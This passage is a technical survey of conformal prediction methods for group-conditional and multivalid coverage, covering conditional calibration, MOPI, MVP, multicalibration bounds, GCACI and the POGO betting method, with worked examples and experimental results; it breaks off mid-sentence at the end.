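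Gibbs and colleagues compared their method, conditional calibration, with the plain additive fit in simulations. The plain fit noticeably undercovered when there was one parameter for every 10 or 20 past cases, while conditional calibration stayed close to the target. The theoretical guarantees are harder to compare. The guarantee for conditional calibration averages over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give poor coverage. The theorem for the plain fit is of a stronger kind, because it guarantees coverage close to the target for most calibration sets, but its error bound shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. In the example with 20 groups and 10,000 cases, that bound is above 1 even before multiplying by its unspecified constant. The bound is evidently pessimistic, given how well the plain fit did with 15,000 cases.

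Gibbs and colleagues show that when labels are numbers, the method can find a single cut-off score instead of trying every label. Apart from borderline cases, if the method rejects one score for the new case, it also rejects every higher score, so a search over scores finds the cut-off. They also give a faster procedure that fits the calibration data once and then updates the fit for each new case.

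### From groups to weights

The same proof works for more than groups. Gibbs and colleagues replace the indicator 1{X in G} in the derivative with any weight function f from a chosen class and require

E[f(X) · (1{Y in C(X)} − (1−α))] = 0 for every f in the class.

The class can range from constants alone, which give marginal coverage, to all functions, which would give exact conditional coverage. Classes in between can contain group indicators, their sums, and smooth weights. For any nonnegative f in the class, coverage would still be right if the frequency of each input changed in proportion to f, as long as labels depended on inputs in the same way as before. If f is a patient's age, for example, the guarantee covers a future population in which 80-year-olds are twice as common, relative to 40-year-olds, as in the calibration data.

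The method gets this guarantee by fitting a threshold from the same class of functions. Using a class with d free parameters reduces accuracy about as much as using d groups. Once d exceeds the number of past cases, the fit can pass through every score, whatever the new score is, so the method returns every label. For richer classes, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty on complicated thresholds. Coverage under a given weighting then misses the target by an amount the user can estimate from the fitted threshold.

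A test of this method used data on crime rates in US communities, with 650 calibration cases and a 90% target. The method had to give exact coverage when each community was weighted by its percentage of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents, and only approximate coverage for other features such as age and income. It reached the target under all four weightings and overall, whereas split conformal prediction did so only overall. The fitted threshold also indicated that coverage was still too low in communities with older residents and too high in those with high median incomes.

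### Choosing among ready-made sets

Deng and colleagues keep the separate thresholds and learn how to choose among them. Their method first runs split conformal prediction in each group, which gives each group its own rule for building prediction sets. It then combines these rules on fresh data, using an algorithm from multi-group learning, where the goal is a single predictor that does nearly as well in every group as the best available candidate for that group. The loss is 1 if the set misses the true outcome and 0 otherwise. For a new case, the final method picks at random among the sets from the groups that the case belongs to.

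With K groups, and with n_G and m_G cases from group G in the two datasets, the following holds for all groups at once with probability at least 1−δ:

miss rate in G ≤ α + c · √(log(K/δ)/n_G + log(K/δ)/m_G),

where c is an unspecified constant. The number of groups enters only through a logarithm. At δ = 0.05, going from 10 groups to 1,000 takes less than twice as many cases per group for the same error. Halving the error takes four times the data, compared with 16 times under the theorem for the plain additive fit (ignoring logarithms). Nor does this result need a smooth distribution of scores, as that theorem does.

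But the bound is one-sided. The loss doesn't penalize larger sets, so the best candidate for an easy group may be one calibrated on a noisier group. Deng and colleagues argue that their random choice will sometimes use the shorter interval, and so give shorter intervals on average than the largest-threshold rule. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and they report no experiments.

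A random choice among sets is also awkward to explain to the person who receives the result. Deng and colleagues describe an alternative without randomness, but its error shrinks only with the cube root of the amount of data. If the groups are nested, like countries, regions and towns, a simple decision tree recovers the faster square-root rate. It starts with the sets for the whole population and switches to a smaller group's own sets only if they miss less often by a clear margin. The theorem's margin is very conservative. With 20 groups and δ = 0.05, a group needs about 550,000 cases before the margin falls to ten percentage points.

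### Changing the shape of the sets

All these methods fix the score in advance and adjust only the threshold. When the label is a single number and the score is the size of the error, the prediction set is an interval, and adjusting the threshold can only widen or narrow it. But if the label has several components, such as a household's spending on housing and on health, the prediction set also has a shape that adjusting the threshold cannot change.

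*Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the shape of the prediction sets during calibration. Its method, MOPI, searches for the sets that minimise the worst weighted coverage error over a class of weight functions, with a penalty on large weights. For a finite list of groups, this amounts to minimising the squared gap between the miss rate and α, averaged over every combination of group memberships. Because a miss is a yes-or-no event, MOPI replaces it with a smooth curve so that it can use gradient methods. The resulting problem is not convex, so the computation may not find the best solution.

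Bao and colleagues' main simulation used labels with two, four or six components and noise whose size varied with a single feature. They compared MOPI with conditional calibration, split conformal prediction, and a localised method that gives more weight to past cases near the new one, all with a coverage target of 90%. For each method, they recorded the lowest coverage across many small neighbourhoods of the feature, averaged over 100 repetitions.

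| Method | 2 components | 4 components | 6 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPI | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.3% |
| Conditional calibration | 84.0% | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| Localised method | 83.7% | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| Split conformal prediction | 81.3% | 76.7% | 78.7% |

MOPI's advantage over conditional calibration is only one to two percentage points, but its sets are much smaller. With two components, MOPI's typical set had about 38% of the volume of conditional calibration's, and with four, about 10%. Much of this difference in size is probably because the other methods could only rescale ellipsoids of one fixed shape, while MOPI trained a neural network to choose a shape for each input. Giving the other methods a score that already adapted its shape would have made the comparison a harder test for MOPI.

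The simulation of group coverage used five groups that did not overlap. MOPI's coverage in these groups was closer to 90% than that of the other methods, and its sets were smaller, but calibrating each group separately would also have worked. The theorem is much less favourable for overlapping groups, because the error grows with the number of membership combinations, although it shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, each with its own parameter, which brings back the small cells that the additive threshold avoids.

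MOPI can also protect groups whose membership is unknown at prediction time, as long as the calibration data record it. The additive threshold cannot, because group membership determines which parameters to add. Bao and colleagues tested this on the same crime data. When the racial make-up of each community was available throughout, MOPI and conditional calibration both reached the target under all four racial weightings. When it was missing from the test data, the other methods fell short for some racial groups, and MOPI's coverage was closer to the target and more even. If the remaining features are only weakly related to group membership and the groups need very different thresholds, the bound on MOPI's coverage error stays large however much data there is.

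## How does multivalid prediction work when an adversary chooses the data?

The group methods described so far learn thresholds from past cases and assume that new cases resemble them. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where that assumption fails. In the first weeks of a pandemic, doctors want to predict how ill each patient will become, but they have little data, the disease keeps spreading to new populations, and outcomes change as treatment improves. ACI can handle a sequence like this, but it controls only the overall number of misses. Running a separate copy of ACI for each group doesn't help a patient who belongs to several groups, because the copies will usually give different thresholds.

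Bastani and colleagues designed an algorithm called MVP (MultiValid Prediction) for data chosen by an adversary. It brings coverage close to the target in every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. It also brings coverage close to the target among rounds whose thresholds fall in the same range, which prevents it from meeting the target with useless prediction sets.

### The game

Bastani and colleagues describe prediction as a repeated game between a learner and an adversary. Each round has three steps.

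1. The adversary, who knows everything that happened in earlier rounds, chooses a context and a probability distribution for the true label's nonconformity score.
2. The learner sees the context, and therefore which groups it belongs to, and picks a threshold.
3. The learner sees the score.

The adversary can choose scores instead of labels, because coverage depends only on whether the score exceeds the threshold. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 1 returns every label, and a threshold of 0 returns almost none. The learner can change the score function between rounds, for example by retraining its model on all the data so far. Because the game doesn't require exchangeable scores, MVP can use every past case for both training and calibration, whereas split conformal prediction has to use separate data for each.

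The learner must choose its threshold partly at random, because an adversary that could predict the threshold exactly could prevent 90% coverage at every threshold. It would pick a score above one half whenever the threshold was below one half, and a score below one half otherwise. Coverage would then be 0% for thresholds below one half and 100% for the rest. In the game, the adversary may know the learner's algorithm but not the result of the current random draw.

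### Why coverage alone is too weak

A learner can meet a 90% coverage target on any sequence with the useless strategy mentioned earlier, which returns every label on nine rounds out of ten and no labels on the tenth.

Requiring coverage within groups doesn't rule this out. If the learner predicts the full set with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise, drawing independently each round, its coverage tends to 90% in every group that keeps recurring, no matter how many groups there are or how they overlap.

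Threshold calibration does rule it out. For each threshold the learner uses, this condition requires coverage at the target level on the rounds with that threshold. The learner above has 100% coverage on the rounds with threshold 1 and 0% on the rounds with threshold 0, so it fails on both. With a threshold-calibrated method, a user who sees a threshold of 12 minutes knows that about 90% of the forecasts with that threshold were within 12 minutes of the truth.

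Exact thresholds may never repeat, so Bastani and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal buckets and treat thresholds in the same bucket together. Multivalid coverage combines this with the groups. For every group G and every bucket i, it requires

|share of covered rounds among those in G with a threshold in bucket i − (1−α)| ≤ a small error,

where the error shrinks as the number of such rounds grows. With 20 groups and 40 buckets, this is 800 separate conditions.

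Both parts are necessary. Without groups, a learner could use one constant threshold for everyone and still be threshold calibrated, as long as that threshold covered 90% of cases overall. Such a learner could miss every case in a small group.

### From multicalibration to thresholds

The idea comes from work on probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast value. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can achieve this in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. But calibration is also an average, so forecasts that are too high for one group can offset forecasts that are too low for another.

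Ursula Hébert-Johnson and others introduced a stronger condition in 2018, called multicalibration. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*, write it as

E[y | p(x) = v, x in G] = v for every forecast value v and every group G.

Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and p(x) is the forecast. Among the members of any group who receive a forecast of 30%, the event must happen 30% of the time.

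Replacing the forecast error y − v with the coverage indicator minus the target, 1{s ≤ τ} − (1−α), turns this into a condition on prediction sets. This difference is the slope of the pinball loss. Multicalibration for quantiles is then the same as multivalid coverage, except for the buckets.

Not every quantity can be multicalibrated. Suppose the label is always 1 for half of all cases and always 0 for the other half. The variance is zero within each half, so a perfect predictor of the variance always predicts zero. Yet the labels across all cases have a variance of 1/4. Quantiles don't have this problem. If each input's threshold covers 90% of the labels at that input, then pooling the inputs that share a threshold still gives 90% coverage. As Hu and colleagues recount, Georgy Noarov and Aaron Roth proved that a quantity can be multicalibrated exactly when it minimises the expected value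 of some loss function. The pinball loss is such a loss function for quantiles.

Gupta and colleagues extend multicalibration to prediction intervals on adversarial data. They first define a single loss that is small only if the coverage error is small for every group and every interval. They then show that a learner who knew the adversary's distribution for the next round could keep this loss from growing much by choosing an interval with the right coverage under that distribution. Finally, the minimax theorem from game theory implies that some randomised strategy does equally well without this knowledge.

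The theorem shows that a suitable strategy exists, but the learner still has to compute it. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm has to solve a very large optimisation problem on every round because an interval has two endpoints, and Bastani and colleagues describe it as impractical. MVP takes a score function as given and only has to choose one number, the threshold, which makes the search easy.

### How MVP chooses a threshold

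For each pair of a group G and a bucket i, MVP keeps two running totals. One is n, the number of past rounds in that group with a threshold in that bucket. The other is the coverage error

V = (number of hits) − (1−α)·n.

At a 90% target, each hit adds 0.1 to V and each miss subtracts 0.9, so V is positive if the pair has had too much coverage and negative if it has had too little.

When a new context x arrives, MVP gives each bucket a weight,

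W_i(x) = sum over the groups G containing x of [exp(ηV/f(n)) − exp(−ηV/f(n))] / f(n).

Here η is a small positive constant, and f(n) = √((n+1)·log^{1+ε}(n+2)) for some ε > 0, which grows slightly faster than √n. Each term has the same sign as V. Dividing V by f(n) compares the error with what chance alone could produce in n rounds. The exponentials give large errors extra weight when several groups disagree.

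The algorithm then follows one of three rules:

- If every weight is positive, coverage has been too high in all the buckets, and MVP uses a threshold of 0.
- If every weight is negative, it uses a threshold of 1.
- Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring buckets, i and i+1, whose weights have opposite signs or include a zero. It chooses a threshold at the boundary between them, i/m, or a tiny distance 1/(rm) below the boundary, where r is a large number set by the user.

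In the third case, the lower threshold belongs to bucket i and the upper one to bucket i+1. MVP chooses the lower one with probability

p = |W_{i+1}| / (|W_i| + |W_{i+1}|).

This makes the average weight, p·W_i + (1−p)·W_{i+1}, exactly zero.

Here is one round with invented numbers, using the earlier delivery groups. A score of 1 corresponds to an error of 40 minutes, the target is 90%, and there are four buckets. The new delivery is both rural and at rush hour. The table uses η = 0.2 and ε = 1, and shows the weights multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

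| Bucket of thresholds | Rush hour: hits / rounds | V | Rural: hits / rounds | V | Combined weight × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 6 / 10 | −3 | 4 / 10 | −5 | −47.2 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 93 / 100 | +3 | 30 / 40 | −6 | −3.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 57 / 60 | +3 | 48 / 50 | +3 | +2.7 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 10 / 10 | +1 | 20 / 20 | +2 | +9.9 |

In the second bucket, rush-hour deliveries have had slightly too much coverage and rural deliveries have had far too little. The rural error is larger and comes from fewer rounds, so the combined weight is negative. The sign changes between the second and third buckets, so MVP randomly chooses between a threshold of 0.5 and one just below it. It chooses the lower one with probability 2.7/(3.6 + 2.7), or about 43%.

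With r = 1,000, the two possible thresholds are 20 minutes and 19.99 minutes, so the random draw barely changes the prediction set and mainly determines which bucket the result is counted in. If MVP draws the lower threshold and the set covers, V in the second bucket rises to 3.1 for rush hour and −5.9 for rural. If the set misses, they fall to 2.1 and −6.9.

For a rush-hour delivery that is not rural, MVP would use only the rush-hour records. In those records the sign changes between the first and second buckets, so the threshold would be about 0.25, or 10 minutes. MVP therefore chooses different thresholds for different combinations of groups without keeping a separate record for any combination.

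### The guarantee and its limits

Let K be the number of groups. Bastani and colleagues prove that, for a suitable η, MVP's coverage error satisfies

|coverage − (1−α)| ≤ c·f(n)/n

for all Km pairs at once, where n is the number of rounds in the pair. The expected value of the smallest c for which this holds is at most of order √(Km·ln(Km)) + ρT. The last term comes from a condition on the scores, explained below.

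The error is close to 1/√n, since that is the approximate size of f(n)/n, and it shrinks about as fast as possible as n grows, because chance alone changes the observed rate by about 1/√n. The earlier bound of Gupta and colleagues was of order √T/n, which is just as good for a pair that includes most of the rounds but much worse for a rare one. For a pair with 10,000 rounds out of a million, √T/n is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01.

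The bound scales much less favourably with the number of pairs. With 20 groups and 40 buckets, and ignoring the ρT term, a single pair would need hundreds of millions of rounds before the theorem's bound fell to ten percentage points. Bastani and colleagues think this is a weakness of their proof and not of the algorithm. They also describe a version that doesn't divide by f(n). Its bound depends only logarithmically on the number of pairs, but has the older form √T/n. In their tests the two versions performed about equally well.

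Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, later achieved both properties in a related problem. Their algorithm predicts a probability for every label and keeps those predictions unbiased on a list of chosen events, such as "this patient is over 60 and the set includes this label". For an event that occurs on n rounds, the bias is of order ln(dET)/√n, where d is the number of labels and E the number of events. With suitable events, the algorithm also gives multivalid coverage without a nonconformity score.

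The condition on the scores, called smoothness, is that for every context the adversary's distribution puts probability at most ρ on any interval of length 1/(rm). Without such a condition, the score could always be exactly 0.9. Every threshold would then cover either always or never, so no threshold would have 90% coverage. A learner could still reach 90% on average by mixing high and low thresholds, but this is the same trick as mixing full and empty sets.

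Smoothness is easy to arrange in practice. If the scores have a density, increasing r shortens the intervals and reduces ρ without adding computing time. If they don't, the user can again add a little random noise. But r must be large compared with T, because the bound contains the product ρT.

### Why the algorithm works

The proof follows a single quantity, the surrogate loss

L = sum over all pairs of [exp(ηV/f(n)) + exp(−ηV/f(n))].

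L starts at 2Km because every V is zero at first. If any pair has a large error relative to f(n), in either direction, L is large. More precisely, the largest value of |V|/f(n) is at most ln(L)/η, so it is enough to show that L grows slowly.

On each round, V changes only for the pairs that contain the new context and the chosen bucket. The change in L has two parts. The first is approximately η times the bucket's weight W_i times (the coverage indicator minus the target). The weights use a difference of exponentials because differentiating the sum of those exponentials produces that difference.

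MVP cancels this first part by choosing its probabilities so that the average weight is zero. This works because the two possible thresholds are so close together that, by smoothness, they have almost the same probability of covering. The adversary can make a hit or a miss likely, but it can't make L grow through this part by more than a factor of about 1 + ηρ in expectation. When all the weights have the same sign, MVP instead uses a threshold of 0 or 1, which pushes the errors back towards zero.

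The second part is a correction of at most 2η²/f(n)² per active pair, relative to L. Bastani and colleagues chose f so that the sum of 1/f(n)² over all n is finite. The corrections for one pair therefore add up to a fixed amount, however long the sequence is. Calling the finite sum κ, the expected value of the largest |V|/f(n) is at most

[ln(2Km) + 2η²κKm + ηρT] / η.

A larger η reduces the first term and increases the second. Balancing the two gives the bound in the theorem.

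### Experiments

Bastani and colleagues first tested MVP on their simulated data with ten yes/no features, which define 20 overlapping groups. The noisy feature added 3.0 to the noise variance, and each of the others added 0.1. They ran 100 trials of 20,000 cases with 40 buckets, and compared MVP with split conformal prediction and the largest-threshold rule. MVP's median coverage was on target in all 20 groups. The largest-threshold rule covered too many cases in every group except the noisy one, and its intervals were wider than MVP's in every group. Part of the difference in width may be because MVP trained its regression model on all past data, while the other two methods reserved half for calibration.

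The California census experiment removes that advantage, because all three methods used the same pretrained income model and started with the same 1,000 calibration cases. Over 100 random samples, MVP again had close to 90% coverage in every group, with narrower intervals than either alternative. In a separate test, with calibration on California data and evaluation on Pennsylvania data, MVP's overall coverage stayed very close to 90%, while split conformal prediction covered significantly more than 90% and used wider intervals.

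For the AMD share prices with added noise, MVP's list of groups was the 20 groups of trading days. Its coverage was close to 90% in all of them, including those where ACI fell short. The smallest group contains about 264 of the 5,283 days, far too few for the theorem to guarantee anything useful, so the guarantee is evidently much weaker than MVP's actual performance on data like these. However, these experiments measured coverage over whole groups, which is a weaker test than checking every pair of group and bucket.

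The clearest test of threshold calibration used an artificial sequence of 5,283 scores that rose in equal steps from 0 to 0.5, the worst case for thresholds taken from past scores. ACI could cover only by returning the full set. It did so on most rounds, but occasionally used a lower threshold and missed. If we treat the scores as errors in a regression problem, ACI's intervals had an average width of 1.839, out of a maximum of 2. MVP's thresholds rose with the scores, and its intervals had an average width of 0.526. Its average threshold was therefore 0.263, slightly above the average score of 0.25.

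The theorem doesn't cover this test, because the scores are fixed numbers and so violate smoothness. The sequence also rises slowly and predictably, which suits MVP. Bharti and colleagues point out that MVP cannot react rapidly to changes in the data. This is partly because it uses running totals. If a bucket has had 95% coverage over 1,000 rounds, its V is 50, and it takes 56 misses in a row to make V negative. On the original AMD data, without groups or added noise, ACI's overall coverage was slightly closer to the target than MVP's, but MVP's thresholds were more stable.

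The stronger guarantee need not make the sets much larger. On 30,000 ImageNet photographs, MVP's sets averaged 2.14 labels and covered 90.2% of the images, compared with 2.05 labels and 90.5% coverage for a conformal method designed to produce small sets.

### How fast can the error shrink?

A bucket in MVP can have 90% coverage even when no threshold in it does. For example, MVP might use two thresholds equally often, one at the bucket's lower end that covers 85% of cases and one just below its upper end that covers 95%. Narrower buckets reduce this problem but contain fewer rounds each, so chance affects their coverage more.

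The same trade-off appears in research on calibrated probability forecasts. The standard measure of error finds the gap between the forecast total and the observed total at each forecast value, then adds up the absolute gaps. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability on each of T rounds and rounds it to one of m values. Rounding adds an error of up to T/m. Each value occurs on about T/m rounds, where random variation adds about √(T/m), so the m values together add √(mT). The rounding error and the random error are equal when m is about T^{1/3}, and the total error is then of order T^{2/3}. Over a million rounds that is 10,000, or an average of one percentage point per round.

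For calibration without groups, a forecaster can do slightly better by sometimes giving a dishonest forecast to cancel out earlier bad luck. In 2025, Yuval Dagan and others proved that the exponent can be lower than 2/3, but did not state by how much. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^{2/3}* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit value, 0.662942288. The best known lower bound has an exponent of about 0.544, so the best possible exponent is still unknown.

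With groups, the best possible error is known to be of order T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors. Noarov and colleagues and, independently, *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ₁-Multicalibration* (2025) achieved this rate, and *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on it in general.

The simplest version of the proof uses contexts that reveal the true probability of the event, and three groups that depend on both the context and the forecast. The groups contain the rounds with forecasts well above, well below, and close to the true probability. A forecaster who often moves forecasts away from the true probability to offset chance deviations in the outcomes builds up a bias in one of the first two groups. Forecasts that stay close to the true probability can't offset these deviations, which accumulate in the third group to order T^{2/3}.

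If the groups depend only on the context, as in MVP, the achievable rate depends on the number of groups. With a fixed number K, one can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups, of which there are up to 2^K. For very long sequences this has the same rate as calibration without groups, but 20 groups could require over a million algorithms. If the number of groups grows in proportion to (log T)³, the T^{2/3} limit applies again, up to logarithmic factors. It is not known what rate is achievable when the number grows more slowly.

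These lower bounds concern probability forecasts, but similar limits apply to thresholds. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) studies independent draws from a fixed population and finds that halving the multicalibration error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for calibration without groups. The result also holds for quantiles of distributions with bounded density. Hu and colleagues give a matching algorithm for adversarial data, with total error of about T^{2/3} if coverage changes gradually as the threshold moves. MVP can still reach an error of about 1/√n because it keeps the number of buckets fixed and allows errors within a bucket to cancel.

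The worst case may also be rare. The algorithm in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single interval of forecast values and splits an interval in two only after using it many times. Its error is still of order T^{2/3} on difficult sequences. But if there are no groups and the probability of the event stays constant except for a few sudden changes, which divide the sequence into J segments, the error is of order √(JT), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and four segments, that is about 2,000 instead of 10,000. The user doesn't need to specify in advance which kind of sequence to expect. So far, the result applies only to forecasts of averages and probabilities, not to thresholds.

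## Can simpler gradient and betting methods give the same group guarantee?

Simpler methods can bring coverage close to the target in every listed group, for any sequence of cases, without MVP's buckets or random draws. They keep one number per group and adjust it after each hit or miss, but they do not guarantee threshold calibration. Ramalingam and colleagues explain the difference in terms of regret, the usual performance measure for algorithms that learn one case at a time.

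### Low regret without coverage

A learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of an alternative chosen with hindsight. For external regret, the alternative is the best single threshold for the whole sequence. Many standard algorithms have external regret that tends to zero per round. With the pinball loss, such an algorithm's average loss is eventually about as low as that of the best fixed threshold, or lower. The best fixed threshold covers about 1−α of the cases, but low regret doesn't guarantee that the algorithm's own coverage is close to 1−α.

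Ramalingam and colleagues give a counterexample with a 50% target. The true label's score alternates between 0.5 and 1, and the learner's threshold alternates between 0.4 and 0.9. The threshold is always 0.1 too low, so every set misses the true label, but the pinball loss is only 0.05 per round. The best fixed threshold averages a loss of 0.125 per round. The learner therefore has a lower loss than the best fixed threshold, but zero coverage. The same happens at a 90% target if the learner alternates between 0.49 and 0.99. Its loss is then 0.009 per round, compared with an average of 0.025 for the best fixed threshold, which is 1.

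This can happen without an adversary. Suppose each case independently has feature A or B with equal probability, and the score is always 0.5 for A and 1 for B. A learner with access to the feature can use the same two thresholds and never cover. Low external regret within every listed group therefore doesn't guarantee coverage either, since the list might contain only the group of all cases. Low external regret implies marginal coverage if the cases are independent draws from one population, the learner doesn't use the input, and the scores are reasonably spread out, because the learner's threshold then cannot be correlated with the next score.

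### Swap regret and threshold calibration

Swap regret uses a stricter comparison, against a rule that replaces each threshold value with another. In the 50% example, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 would reduce the loss to zero, so the learner's swap regret stays at 0.05 per round.

If swap regret is low, each threshold value nearly minimises the pinball loss over the rounds on which the learner used it, so the average slope of the loss on those rounds is close to zero. That slope equals the coverage minus the target, so coverage on those rounds is close to 1−α, which is threshold calibration. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret and threshold calibration imply each other for thresholds on a finite grid, assuming that the scores on each threshold's rounds are neither too concentrated nor too sparse in any part of their range. Applying the same argument within each group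 shows that low swap regret in every group is nearly equivalent to multivalid coverage.

Algorithms with low swap regret in every group already exist and can also provide MVP's guarantee. But converting a regret bound into a coverage bound loses accuracy. If the total swap regret is R, the bound on the coverage error for a threshold used on n rounds is of order √(R/n), plus terms that depend on the grid and the scores. If R is 1,000 after a million rounds, the bound for a threshold used 10,000 times is about 0.3, ignoring constants and those additional terms.

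### One gradient step per group

ACI's coverage guarantee holds because its updates add up to a running count of excess misses. The proof doesn't require low regret, which gradient descent with a constant step may not have. Ramalingam and colleagues extend this argument to groups in a method called GCACI (Group Conditional ACI).

GCACI uses the same additive threshold as the batch method, with one parameter λ_G per group, starting at zero. A miss raises the parameters of the case's groups by η(1−α), and a hit lowers them by ηα. With η = 0.1 and a 90% target, a miss on a rural delivery at rush hour raises both the rural and the rush-hour parameters by 0.09. The threshold then rises by 0.18 for rural rush-hour deliveries and by 0.09 for rural deliveries at other times.

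Suppose a group has had T_G rounds, and H of them were hits. Only these rounds change the group's parameter, so

λ_G = η[(1−α)(T_G − H) − αH] = η[(1−α)T_G − H].

Dividing by ηT_G gives

(1−α) − coverage in G = λ_G / (ηT_G).

For example, if η = 1, the target is 90% and a group's parameter is 2 after 1,000 rounds, the group has had 898 hits, so its coverage is 89.8%. The coverage error tends to zero as long as the parameter grows more slowly than T_G.

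With a single group, the parameter is the threshold itself, which stays bounded for the same reason as in ACI. With several groups, large parameters of opposite sign can cancel. For example, a rush-hour parameter of 50 and a rural parameter of −49.5 give a threshold of 0.5 for a delivery that belongs to both groups.

The proof therefore follows the sum of the squared parameters. Let the scores lie between 0 and 1, let α be at most a half, and let K be the number of groups. If the threshold on a round is τ, then

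- after a miss, the sum rises by at most η²(1−α)²K + 2η(1−α)τ, and τ is below 1 because it was below the score;
- after a hit, the sum changes by at most η²α²K − 2ηατ, and τ is at least 0 because it was at least the score.

In either case, the sum grows by at most η²(1−α)²K + 2η(1−α) per round. After T rounds, no parameter can be larger than the square root of T times this amount. Dividing by ηT_G gives

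|coverage in G − (1−α)| ≤ √(T(K(1−α)² + 2(1−α)/η)) / T_G.

This holds even if an opponent sees the threshold before choosing the score. It needs no random draws and no smoothness condition.

Parameters can grow as fast as √T if the method allows fractional group membership. Ramalingam and colleagues give an example with one group, where the case at round t has a membership weight of about 1/(2√t) and the score is always 1. Each miss raises the parameter, but the weights shrink too fast for the threshold to reach 1, so the method misses every time. This is consistent with the bound because the group's total weight also grows only as √T.

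For ordinary yes/no groups, they conjecture that the parameters grow much more slowly, and perhaps stay below a limit that depends only on the number of groups. In their experiments the largest parameter stayed below a small constant, so the coverage error shrank in proportion to 1/T_G.

Gradient descent belongs to a family of algorithms called follow the regularised leader. These choose the parameters that minimise a linear approximation of past losses plus a penalty on the parameters. Ramalingam and colleagues prove a similar coverage bound for the whole family, with the slope of the penalty in place of λ_G/η.

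### Decaying steps and averaged thresholds

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) independently developed similar results as part of a general theory in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*. A sequence of parameters is in gradient equilibrium if the average slope of the loss tends to zero. For the pinball loss, this means coverage at the target level. For squared error, it means predictions are neither too high nor too low on average.

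Gradient equilibrium and low regret do not imply each other. Take the loss |θ|, which is smallest at zero. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... has vanishing regret, but the slope is 1 on every round. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, ... has an average slope of zero, but its loss stays at 1. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) connects gradient equilibrium to Blackwell approachability, an older idea from game theory in which a player tries to steer the average of a vector of payoffs into a target set. For group coverage, the vector would hold each group's coverage error, and the target would be zero in every entry.

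As with ACI, a constant step keeps the thresholds moving even after the data have settled. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani also analyse steps that shrink as η₀t^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, which can give low external regret as well as coverage. For a group that makes up a fixed share of the rounds, the bound on the coverage error then shrinks in proportion to T^(−(1−a)/2), compared with T^(−1/2) for a constant step. With a = 1/2, the usual choice for low regret, the bound shrinks only as about T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for a constant step.

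*Normalization is Enough* (Lyu and Cheung, 2026) changes a different part of GCACI. It sets the threshold to the average of the parameters for the groups that contain the case, instead of their sum. In GCACI, a miss on a case in 12 groups raises the threshold for similar cases 12 times as much as it would with a single group. Averaging removes this effect. The parameter updates stay the same, so each parameter still records its group's coverage error.

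Averaging also allows a bound on the parameters that does not grow with T, much like the one Ramalingam and colleagues conjecture for GCACI. But this bound doubles with each extra group. Bharti and colleagues calculate that with 25 groups it improves on GCACI's √T bound only after about 45 trillion rounds. Still, in a regression test with changing data, the averaged version followed the target more closely than existing methods and returned substantially smaller sets. Lyu and Cheung also used it to filter the documents that a search system passes to a language model, and it kept far fewer while still including most of the relevant ones.

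### Betting instead of a step size

All these gradient methods need the user to choose a step size. If it is too small, the method reacts slowly to changes, and if it is too large, the thresholds swing widely. Testing step sizes on past data may not help, because a later change in the data can make a different step size better.

Bharti and colleagues remove this choice in POGO (Portfolios for Online Group Conformal). POGO extends UP-OCP, a method Tuo Liu and others developed for marginal coverage. Each group has an imaginary betting game with a starting wealth of 1/K. Before each round, POGO bets a fraction β of the game's wealth W that the prediction set will miss. At a 90% target, each unit bet earns 0.9 after a miss and loses 0.1 after a hit, so the bet is fair if the set misses 10% of the time. A negative β is a bet on a hit. A game's wealth changes only on rounds that belong to its group.

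The group's parameter is the amount staked, λ_G = βW, and the threshold is again the sum of the parameters of the case's groups. For yes/no groups, the fraction has a simple formula:

r = (misses in G so far + ½) / (rounds in G so far + 1),

β = (r − α) / (α(1−α)).

Here, r is approximately the group's miss rate so far. If r is above α, the bet is on more misses, which raises the group's parameter and widens its sets. A miss multiplies the wealth by r/α, and a hit multiplies it by (1−r)/(1−α).

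Suppose there are two groups and a 90% target, and one group has had 10 misses in 50 rounds. Then r is 0.206, β is 1.18 and the game's wealth is 0.52, so the parameter is 0.61. Another miss would raise the parameter to 1.43, and a hit would lower it to 0.52. GCACI would change the parameter by fixed amounts whatever the group's record, but POGO makes larger changes as evidence of undercoverage builds up.

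The proof relies on two facts about wealth. First, the total wealth of all the games grows slowly. On a miss, the score is above the threshold τ, and the games together gain (1−α)τ. On a hit, they lose ατ, which is at least zero. If scores are between 0 and 1, total wealth after T rounds is therefore at most 1 + (1−α)T.

Second, the betting rule earns nearly as much as betting the best fixed fraction of wealth, chosen with hindsight. The rule is a version of the universal portfolio, Thomas Cover's 1991 investment strategy. If a group's coverage stayed well above or below the target, some fixed bet would have been very profitable, so the game's wealth would have grown exponentially. But total wealth grows at most in proportion to T, so the coverage error must shrink.

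For scores between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

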